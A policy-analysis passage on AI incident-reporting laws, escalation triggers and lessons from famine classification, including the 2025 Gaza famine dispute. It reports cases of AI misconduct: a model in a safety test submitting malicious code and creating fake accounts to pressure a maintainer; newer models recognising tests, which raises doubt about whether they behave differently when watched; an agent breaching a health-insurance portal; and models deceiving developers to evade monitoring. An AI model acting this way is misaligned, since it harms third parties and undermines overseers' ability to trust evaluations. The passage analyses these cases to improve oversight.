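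A trigger can also fail to release money when people need it. African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, insures governments against drought. In 2016 its model estimated that drought had affected about 21,000 people in Malawi, too few for a payout, when more than 6 million needed food aid. The model assumed a slower-growing maize than the one farmers had planted. The agency corrected the error and paid $8.1 million, but the money arrived months late. People therefore need a way to override an automatic trigger.

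### What AI developers must report

AI law now has triggers fixed in advance, but they mostly require a company to report an incident and do not require anyone to respond to it.

The EU AI Act contains two such duties. Under Article 73, as the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) explains, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants. A serious incident involves one of four outcomes:

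- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Commission's notice gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since changed the timetable. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new dates for incident reporting as 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The EU AI Act's *Article 113* postpones the sections that define high-risk systems. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different part of the Act, but it applies to providers of high-risk systems, so it cannot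 bind anyone until those definitions apply.

The second duty requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the Commission. *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025) describes these models as ones with very advanced computing capabilities that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. A voluntary Code of Practice sets the reporting deadlines. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

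In the United States, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
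- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

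The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same four definitions but set a shorter deadline. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to two law firm summaries, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

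| Law | Who reports | To whom | Normal deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure | No duty to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | European Commission | 2 to 15 days under the Code | No duty to publish reports |
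| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| Illinois | Frontier developers | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Anonymised yearly summary by January 2029 |

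In all three states, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois can start sooner, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

The three states exempt the reports themselves from public-records requests. If a company reported an incident in February 2027, the public might first see it in January 2028, as part of a total. A yearly total comes too late for an early warning, so a working group would need confidential access to the reports. The state laws let officials pass reports to other parts of government, so the group might get that access if a government body hosted it.

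A less prominent provision may be the most useful for projections. It requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

All three laws depend on a threshold of computing power, so they would not cover a company that trained an equally dangerous model using less. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027.

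### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether triggers like these catch the incidents they are meant to. They considered the law as it stood in April 2026, reviewed reporting rules in other fields and combined the recurring elements into a framework of eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order.

| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did an AI system help cause the event? |
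| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for instance as a military matter? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together. |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach Level 4 or 5? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? |
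| 7. Irreversibility | Could permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a fault that affects other systems or countries? |

The three outcomes are "escalate", which means that countries need to coordinate; "alert", which means that they should share information or offer support; and "discard", which means that no international response is necessary. The outcome is "escalate" if an incident meets the third criterion, or if it reaches Level 4 and spreads across borders.

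The researchers then worked through ten incidents, asking at which step each would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users made sexualised deepfakes with Grok | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
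| An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | Warning sign with limited direct harm |
| An alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israeli forces reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard | Military use |
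| OpenAI allegedly did not report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| A Russian influence campaign | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting damage |
| A Russian network planted false stories for chatbots to learn | Escalate | Pattern, spread and lasting damage |

The framework worked best for sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. Gomez and colleagues conclude that a trigger depends on two earlier layers: definitions of harm and data that someone holds. For example, a rule about emotional dependence cannot work if nobody has defined or measured that dependence.

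The same team designed the framework and judged the cases, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently. The ten incidents were chosen for their importance, so they can't show how many false alarms the framework would raise among thousands of trivial ones. Discarding the school shooting case makes sense if the subject is harm that AI causes, but it leaves a gap, because a company may have held a warning of violence that the police needed.

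### Why several Level 3 scores did not make a Level 4

The deepfakes and the psychological harm both scored Level 3 in several categories, but neither reached Level 4 in any, although regulators treated both as severe. The scale rates each category separately and has no rule for combining the ratings, so an incident at Level 3 in four categories has the same top rating as one at Level 3 in a single category. The main injuries, such as distress and loss of dignity, also do not match the scale's numerical descriptions.

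Gomez and colleagues nevertheless report that both incidents escalated at the severity step once they had grouped the individual cases. The framework requires Level 4 for escalation at this step, so they seem to have relied on their judgement of the total harm rather than the scale's wording. That judgement may be right, but a regulator applying the scale literally would have reached a different result.

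A rule that three scores of Level 3 make a Level 4 might count one injury three times, because a single fake image can cause distress, invade someone's privacy and damage their dignity. IPC analysts avoid this by placing each household in a single phase before they count, and clinicians could do the same for people harmed by chatbots.

Severity also depends on who the victim is. Gomez and colleagues propose raising the rating when an incident affects children or people with psychosis. Developers already make this kind of distinction when they estimate users' ages.

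### Waiting for harm

Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause regulators to miss incidents. One is that most triggers in the EU AI Act and SB 53 require confirmed harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but have no way of seeing what the thief does with them.

Under SB 53's provision on stolen model weights, a developer must report a theft only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues also list property damage, but that comes from the law's section on whistleblowers. The law is therefore weaker on this point than they describe. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision, though losses above $1 billion might qualify as a catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues are right that the trigger for deception by a model requires no confirmed harm. The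 EU's Code is stricter than SB 53 on theft, since it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a theft of weights, within five days.

As a remedy, Gomez and colleagues propose a list of events that companies must always report. The International Health Regulations, an agreement that binds nearly every country, similarly require governments to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. The list would cover only events that meet three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

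This is probably the easiest remedy to adopt if the list is short. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, but no equivalent test shows that a chatbot has helped someone build a weapon. Officials would get thousands of useless reports if every question about toxins counted, but if they required proof of help, the report might come after an attack. The list could begin with events that engineers can recognise, such as the theft of model weights or an AI system disabling its own monitoring. Weapons experts could then define what counts as serious help.

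### Many small incidents with one cause

The second pattern is assessing each incident alone. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, a rate of roughly 160,000 a day. One image might rate Level 2 or 3, but millions together would rate Level 4 or 5. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a "single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and attacks at financial firms, requires firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause. Suppose 40 banks each lose €30,000 to criminals using the same cloned voice. Each loss is below DORA's threshold of €100,000, but the total is €1.2 million. No bank could discover the total from its own records, so someone must receive reports from all of them, including reports of losses below the threshold.

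It is hard to decide what counts as a shared cause. Grouping cases by model would combine nearly everything that goes wrong with ChatGPT, while grouping them by prompt would separate cases that belong together. Gomez and colleagues distinguish technical, capability and contextual causes, each with its own time window. An analyst would still have to choose a rule, and should publish it before seeing the total.

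Company data alone would not be enough. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues believe that even complete data from every developer would not have revealed the pattern.

### Thresholds that companies cannot test

The third pattern concerns legal definitions. Before a company can report a breach of fundamental rights under the EU AI Act, it must work out which laws apply, what would breach them and how a breach would appear in its logs. The Act's definition is broad enough to cover many harms, but two careful companies could apply it differently.

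Gomez and colleagues present SB 53 as the opposite extreme because of its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, but those numbers define catastrophic risk and directly decide only one of the statute's four triggers. A single injury is enough for two of the others. The gap they describe is still real, because their example, a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, would probably meet none of the four triggers.

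DORA's thresholds lie between these extremes. They include effects on more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, a disruption lasting over 24 hours, and effects in at least two EU countries. A company can check each one within a day. Similar thresholds would suit AI fraud and service failures, but someone would have to define psychological harm before counting it.

### Tolerances for standing conditions

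The last pattern is applying triggers designed for events to harms that never stop. Psychological harm from chatbots occurs in many countries every day, so a rule about harm that crosses borders would always apply. Officials will soon ignore the rule if it always triggers an escalation, but a serious harm goes unreported if it never does.

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerances like those in finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set level. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. Companies would have to agree on categories, then measure continuously, before they could set the limits. At present they publish occasional studies with different definitions, so nobody can add up or compare their figures. OpenAI counts users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Anthropic,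 in a study of 1.5 million conversations, found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

Measuring the change would also require a lot of data. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07 percent, an auditor would expect to find seven such people in a random sample of 10,000 users, but could easily find four or ten by chance. Telling 0.07 percent from 0.08 percent would take a sample of about a million users in each period, so the companies would need automated measurement with human checks.

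A greater weakness is that a baseline can make existing harm look acceptable. If 500,000 people are in distress at the start, an alarm that responds only to change won't go off while the number stays the same. A steady rate can also hide growth in the number of people affected. Regulators should therefore set three limits for a standing condition: on the share of users affected, the number of people affected and sudden increases. The Bank of England's rules are a precedent for a fixed limit, since they require firms to define the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. Severity phases could also provide fixed limits because they describe absolute conditions.

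### What each phase should require

The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a common form for recording AI incidents, with 29 criteria selected from 88 candidates. Seven are mandatory, including the severity of the impact. The form would make reports easier to compare, but it does not specify who must act when an incident is severe.

An AI body could keep the IPC's separation between analysis and response while requiring other institutions to answer. The rules below illustrate this for the imaginary country's fraud scale, with invented deadlines.

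| Phase | Who must act | Duty | Source of power and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minimal | Statistics office | Repeat the survey every year | Regular budget |
| 2 Stressed | Banks and phone companies | Publish a plan for tighter checks within 60 days | Their own funds |
| 3 Crisis | Financial regulator | Within 30 days, order measures or publish reasons for not doing so | Powers over licensed firms |
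| 4 Emergency | Finance ministry | Start paying hardship grants within 14 days | A fund that banks, phone companies and AI developers pay into beforehand |
| 5 Catastrophe | Cabinet | Decide within 48 hours whether to restrict remote payments | Emergency law and the national budget |

Only the grants in Phase 4 are automatic. In Phase 3 the regulator must respond but can choose its response, because a phase does not show which remedy will work. Automatic action makes most sense when a false alarm would do little damage. Paying grants to a few thousand victims who could have waited wastes some money, whereas blocking remote payments by mistake could stop wages and rent across the country.

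Linking money to a phase would increase the pressure on the analysts. Food analysts already classify a suspiciously high number of areas just below the Phase 3 threshold. The ministry could therefore also release grants when a second measure, such as the number of refund claims, passes a fixed level. The review committee should be able to release grants if both measures miss an obvious emergency, as the drought model did in Malawi.

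Raising the money looks feasible in the case of fraud. The New York State Senate made large AI developers pay proportional shares of the cost of running its reporting system. A levy for victims would be more contentious, because a developer could argue that it was paying for scams that used a competitor's model or no AI at all. Banks and phone companies would have the same complaint about each other. Basing the shares on measured losses would be fairer but take years of data, so the first levy would probably have to be based on revenue.

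For other harms, the power to act and the money are more divided between organizations. A chatbot's developer can change how it replies to people in distress, while a health ministry pays for the crisis line they call. California's emergency office can review and forward incident reports, but SB 53 does not let it suspend a model. The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and can fine the provider if it refuses. Neither body could recall a model that people had already downloaded.

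In that case, the likely victims would have to do most of the work. After a warning about cyberattacks, a small hospital might have only days to prepare and no engineer to spare. A fund with a trigger agreed in advance could pay for outside engineers during those days, if the hospital had already chosen them and signed the contract.

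## Concealment and adversaries who adapt

A warning about cyberattacks may give a hospital a few days to prepare, but the attackers can read it too. Fraudsters, state operators and companies with something to lose can, unlike a drought, change what they do in response.

An indicator can become less reliable because the working group relies on it. If banks delay large first payments, criminals might split each theft into several small payments, and the group would report fewer large losses even though victims lost as much as before. A state that knows investigators look for clusters of new accounts can hire real people to post instead. A developer whose monthly figures help decide the phase could narrow its definition of an incident, or stop looking for a harm it would rather not report.

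The record would then consist mainly of what careless people did. A low phase could mean that a harm was rare or that those responsible had hidden it well. Auditing past projections might not reveal which, because hidden harm would also be missing from the outcome data. Such a system could be worse than none if a ministry saw "Phase 1" and cut its budget for investigators.

### Famines have adversaries too

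Armed conflict has been a main cause of most recent famines, so it is too simple to contrast AI harm with drought. IPC (2024) lists four famines in the preceding 15 years, in Somalia, South Sudan (twice) and Sudan, and attributes them mainly to conflict and erratic weather. NPR's *A declaration of famine is rare. It's now happened twice in 2025* (2025) reports further famine findings that year, in Gaza and again in Sudan. In Ethiopia and Sudan, governments at war also tried to delay or discredit the analysts' findings.

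People who control a blockade read the famine bulletins. The IPC Famine Review Committee's *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025) describes a cycle in Gaza. Restrictions on supplies increase hunger, the IPC issues an alert, more supplies enter and malnutrition eases. A few months later the restrictions return. The committee points out that the warring parties, unlike people facing a drought, can control the causes of the hunger, which are the fighting and the limits on deliveries. *Tracking Gaza's Descent into Famine*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an early example. The IPC warned in March 2024 that famine was "imminent", and aid increased from May to August before declining again.

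Food analysts already make forecasts about people who may react to the forecasts. A government can keep surveyors out of a camp, but it can't change what starvation does to a child's body. The harm looks much the same from one famine to the next, so analysts who get in, or who meet people coming out, know what to measure. A fraudster, however, can hide a crime and also invent a new one that the monitors' questions don't cover. We can learn much more from the famine system about concealment than about detecting new kinds of crime.

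### Classifying places that analysts cannot reach

An area with too little evidence normally stays grey on an IPC map. If that rule had no exceptions, anyone could prevent a classification by closing a road to keep out the people collecting evidence. The IPC manual therefore allows weaker evidence in some cases but makes other requirements stricter.

| Classification | Direct evidence on food, malnutrition and deaths | Other evidence |
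|---|---|---|
| Famine | Reliable (R2) for all three | Four pieces at R1 |
| Famine Likely | R1 for at least two, or permitted substitutes | Four pieces at R1 |
| Any phase, in an area with little or no access | R0 for at least two; for all three if the phase is Famine | Two pieces at R1 from the current season |

In 2022, the IPC replaced the name "Famine Likely" with "famine with reasonable evidence", the wording that FEWS NET also uses. The old name sounded like a forecast or a milder condition. FEWS NET explains that famine with "reasonable" evidence is just as severe as famine with "solid" evidence. Both classifications use the same famine thresholds, and only the analysts' certainty differs.

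R0 evidence can come from a helicopter visit of a few hours. Analysts might count graves, ask whether people have gone whole days without eating, and measure children's upper arms. They can also measure people who have just fled, allowing for the length of the journey. They can apply findings from one camp to similar camps, but need at least three sites to cover a whole district. They must record whom they measured and how that choice could bias the results, since children at a clinic, for example, are more likely to be ill.

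If nobody has measured food consumption, analysts may infer it from at least four pieces of evidence. They must use at least two of three methods: calibrating a local indicator that has no global threshold, extrapolating from another time or place, and reasoning from causes to effects. In areas without access, the data should be no more than three to five months old. The classification is valid only briefly, analysts can't update its projection, and they don't publish a table of the number of people in each phase. A special symbol on the map marks the reduced evidence, and outsiders review the result if the Global Support Unit didn't help produce it.

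Inference has limits even under these rules. In South Sudan's Pibor county in 2020, about three-quarters of the people lived in the west, where data were available. But the IPC Famine Review Committee (2020) declined to extend the western findings to the east, because livelihoods, flooding and fighting differed between the two. In Tigray in 2021, the committee decided it had too little evidence to confirm a famine, according to the NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza*.

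An AI working group without access to a company's logs could follow similar rules. It could interview former employees and customers, examine court filings, and compare the product with a similar one whose developer had cooperated. It would then publish a phase classification that is valid for only a short time and labelled as based on reduced evidence, without estimating the number of victims.

### Gaza, August 2025

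The IPC Famine Review Committee found famine with reasonable evidence in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, for 1 July to 15 August (*Conclusions and Recommendations*, 2025). It was the committee's fifth review of Gaza and its first famine finding there. The analysis team had classified the area only as "at least" Phase 4 because it could not reach a conclusion about deaths. Reuters (2025) reported an IPC estimate that 514,000 people across the Gaza Strip, close to a quarter of the population, were in famine conditions.

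Israel demanded a retraction and set out its case in detail in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli military body that handles the entry of aid into Gaza.

| Famine threshold | The committee's evidence | Israel's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of households with an extreme lack of food | A telephone survey in which 36% reported very severe hunger | A second survey found 12% |
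| 30% of children acutely malnourished by weight for height, or 15% by arm measurement | Arm measurements above 15%, doubling about every four weeks | The complete July data averaged 12.2%, and the arm threshold should be about 23% |
| 2 deaths per 10,000 people a day | No survey for the period; inference from hospital reports, disease and malnutrition | Famine would mean 100 to 200 deaths a day, far more than anyone had recorded |

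COGAT at first alleged that the IPC had lowered a threshold from 30 to 15 percent "for this report alone", according to Ynet's *'Distortion of reality'*. The allegation was wrong, because the 2021 manual already contained the 15 percent threshold for arm measurements and the committee had used it in Gaza since March 2024. Alex de Waal, head of the World Peace Foundation, told the BBC that using arm measurements was standard practice when fuller data were missing.

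Israel's later argument about the same threshold is stronger. The two measures of malnutrition identify different children, so analysts need to know how they relate locally, but nobody had a survey from Gaza that used both. The committee took nine surveys from the Middle East and found that the median rate by weight for height was 1.9 times the median by arm measurement. Dividing 30 percent by 1.9 gives about 16 percent, close to the standard threshold. Israel calculated a ratio of 1.3, which gives about 23 percent. The committee acknowledges that different methods of calculation give somewhat different ratios.

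If malnutrition was doubling every four weeks, it would have gone from 15 to 23 percent in about two and a half weeks. The choice of ratio would then have affected when the famine began more than whether it happened. But Israel also disputes the doubling, which the committee had made harder to defend. The table in the committee's annex showed no clear rise during July. Israel says the committee explained a week later that it had used a larger, unpublished dataset received on 12 August. The committee says that small differences in how organisations processed the data did not change any classification. Even so, outsiders could not check the report's most contested finding against the data behind it.

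Israel and the committee also disagree about which way the screening data were biased. Many of the measurements came from clinics and feeding programmes, where Israel argues that malnourished children are over-represented. The committee thinks the data probably understated malnutrition, because screening often left out children already in treatment and many of those measured were receiving extra food. Both effects are plausible, and only a random survey could show which was larger. Aid agencies had prepared one during the ceasefire of early 2025, but the fighting resumed before they could carry it out. De Waal accuses Israel of blocking data collection and then complaining about the data.

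The evidence on deaths was the weakest. Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition by 15 August, with a recent average of six a day. Even the lower end of Israel's range is about 17 times that average. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the famine threshold also covers people who die of disease because hunger has weakened them. The committee added that many people were dying at home, and that doctors might record a death as an injury when malnutrition had stopped the wound from healing. These are good reasons to expect a large undercount, but they don't show that it was large enough to meet the threshold. Since the committee had to infer that this threshold had been met, its finding depends heavily on the evidence for the other two, including the disputed arm measurements.

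Israel also accused committee members of political bias and, according to This is Beirut's *Israel Demands UN-Backed Monitor Retract Gaza Famine Report* (2025), said it would take evidence of misconduct to the IPC's donors. The committee's record is a reasonable answer to the charge that it wanted to find famine. It had reviewed Gaza four times without doing so. In May 2024 it rejected FEWS NET's analysis of northern Gaza as not plausible on the available evidence (World Peace Foundation, 2024).

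North Gaza, the governorate next to Gaza City, remained unclassified. The committee believed conditions there were similar or worse, but it had too little evidence about the remaining people. CSIS concludes that North Gaza would probably have been classified as in famine too if there had been data. The IPC's special rules therefore reduced the advantage of keeping analysts out but did not remove it.

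In December 2025 the committee reaffirmed its August finding and warned that a risk of famine persisted. The next July, Metz and Shurafa (2026) reported in *Famine has ended in Gaza. But the gains are fragile* that less fighting and more aid had improved conditions, though most families still had far too little to eat. Halabi (2026) reports in *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?* that COGAT also rejected this milder analysis. Reuters' *Two-thirds of Gaza may face acute hunger by year-end despite improvements* (2026) attributes the expected deterioration to aid cuts caused by a lack of funds. The improvement is not evidence that the August finding was wrong, because supplies had begun to increase while the committee was meeting.

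An AI body should expect the same scrutiny from any company or state that it embarrasses. It would be safer if it agreed on conversions between indicators before a crisis, and published each phase and the exact dataset behind it on the same day.

### Who hides AI harm, and how

Attackers can switch between tools and combine them. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America with apparently unwitting local staff, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. OpenAI could find the prompts in its logs, and a local journalist might have noticed the research centre, but neither would have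 seen the whole campaign. If the operators switched to a downloaded model, OpenAI's count of campaigns would fall even if the campaign continued.

Measuring harm to victims avoids part of this problem. Fraud victims lose money whichever trick the thief uses, so a survey of losses still works when methods change. Surveys work less well for political manipulation, because people who believed a forged document usually don't know it was forged.

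Developers hold much of the evidence and may disclose it late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A working group that met in July would have classified the risk from AI agents without knowing about the breach, and a three-month projection could have begun and expired before the government found out.

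The delay doesn't prove that OpenAI hid anything, since a company must first discover what its agent did and whose system it entered. California's reporting law might not have helped, because companies' reports under it go to a state office, not to foreign governments.

An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but more often said they were being tested. The attack rate alone can't show whether the newer models are safer or whether part of the improvement appears only in tests.

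A model that causes harm in a test has shown that it can do so. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model often recognises the test, so analysts should give it a lower reliability score until records of ordinary use support it.

False reports cause the opposite error by adding harm that never happened. The Iranian operators in OpenAI's October disclosure used seven fake journalist identities, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. Nothing suggests these articles were about AI incidents. But the OECD's monitor takes its cases from the news without verifying the articles, so someone could use the same technique to invent an incident and damage a competitor. Food analysts faced a similar problem with the Houthi-led surveys in northern Yemen. An AI body should trace reports to their origin and count ten articles based on one claim as one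 piece of evidence.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Analysts can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. The method, called capture–recapture, began with counts of wild animals, and the Famine Review Committee cited research that used it to estimate deaths in Gaza. If the lists are independent, the total is roughly:

total cases = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists

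Suppose the police know of 300 voice-clone scams, a bank association knows of 200, and 30 are on both lists. The bank association has found a tenth of the cases known to the police, so it has probably found about a tenth of all cases. Since it knows of 200, the estimated total is 2,000, although the two lists together contain only 470.

Concealment and false reports distort this estimate in opposite directions. Scams that victims are too ashamed to report to anyone are missing from both lists, which makes the estimate too low. If someone adds 100 invented scams to the bank association's list, the overlap stays at 30 and the estimate rises to 3,000. The method is useful for ordinary under-reporting, but analysts must verify a sample of each list before relying on the estimate.

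### Does publishing a warning help attackers?

Most of an IPC-style warning would be of little use to a criminal. Fraudsters already know they are targeting older people, so they would learn little from a notice that adults over 75 are in Phase 4. They would learn much more from a description of a new method, the exact amount at which a bank delays a payment, or a map of the channels that nobody monitors. A note explaining why an area is grey could also reveal an unmonitored channel. The group could publicly name the organisation that holds the missing figure and tell only the banks which payment channel is involved.

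Security researchers have long had to decide when to publish dangerous details. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a software flaw privately to the developer and sets a date for making it public. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, normally allows 90 days for a fix, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. Since July 2025, it has also announced the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without explaining how the flaw works.

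An AI body could split its warnings in the same way. It would publish the phase and advice for the public immediately, share the method with organisations that could block it, and release the details on a fixed date. The delay should be shorter if criminals already know the method, because secrecy would then mainly keep potential victims uninformed. A fixed date also prevents a developer from delaying publication to avoid embarrassment.

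The comparison with software is imperfect because some AI harms can't be patched. Nobody can recall a downloaded model or stop people from trusting a familiar voice, so 90 days might pass without any remedy. Some details, such as how to get a model's help with a weapon, may have to stay secret indefinitely. Someone other than the developer should decide which details stay secret and review that decision every year, or companies could use the exception to hide ordinary failures.

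Publicity can also pressure whoever is causing the harm, as the temporary increases in supplies to Gaza suggest. This is more likely to work on a company with customers or a government with allies than on an anonymous fraud ring.

### What the remedies can and cannot reach

Four common proposals would each help with a different part of the problem.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses best | What it leaves unsolved |
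|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Developers that withhold what their staff know | Harm that no employee has noticed |
| Confidential reporting | Delay caused by fear of blame or lawsuits | Deliberate concealment |
| Independent access | Misleading definitions, and differences between tests and real use | Attackers who use downloaded models |
| Random audits | Regular omissions from a company's reports | Rare incidents and false outside reports |

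California's SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger to the authorities, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, unless the company has violated SB 53 itself. This provision would probably not protect an engineer who reported that a company had redefined fraud to improve its figures. A working group would need a broader rule that covers contractors and anyone who reports that a company has given the group false data.

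Confidential reporting suits people who would disclose a mistake if doing so did not ruin them. American aviation has had such a system since 1976. Pilots and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA cannot punish anyone, which makes it easier to trust. With a similar system for AI, a working group could have learned of an agent's breach while the company was still investigating. But a confidential report should not delay notice to the victim, and a company that had decided to hide an incident would have no reason to file one.

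Independent access would let outsiders examine logs, definitions and monitoring systems. They could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, which is probably the best available check on whether the model recognises when it is being tested. The comparison would still miss anything the company's systems failed to record. Access also depends on the company's goodwill unless the law guarantees it, and evaluators who expect to need permission again next year have a reason to soften their findings. Food analysts have a similar reason when a government controls their travel permits.

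Random audits work well against companies that regularly leave incidents out of their reports. Suppose a company omits 5 percent of the incidents in its internal records. An auditor who picks 60 recorded incidents at random and checks whether the company reported each one has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one omission. If the company omits only 1 percent, the chance falls to about 45 percent. A single serious breach is much harder to find this way. If it occurred in one of 100,000 agent sessions, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 1 percent chance of including it. Random audits and employee tips are therefore more useful together, because a tip could tell the auditor where to look.

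None of the four reaches a criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. Evidence of that crime has to come from victims, banks and police, and it will usually arrive late. A working group could at least avoid treating a lack of evidence as a sign of safety, by refusing to publish Phase 1 for any harm whose perpetrators control most of the evidence. That harm would stay grey until a source the perpetrators did not control, such as a random survey of possible victims, supported Phase 1.
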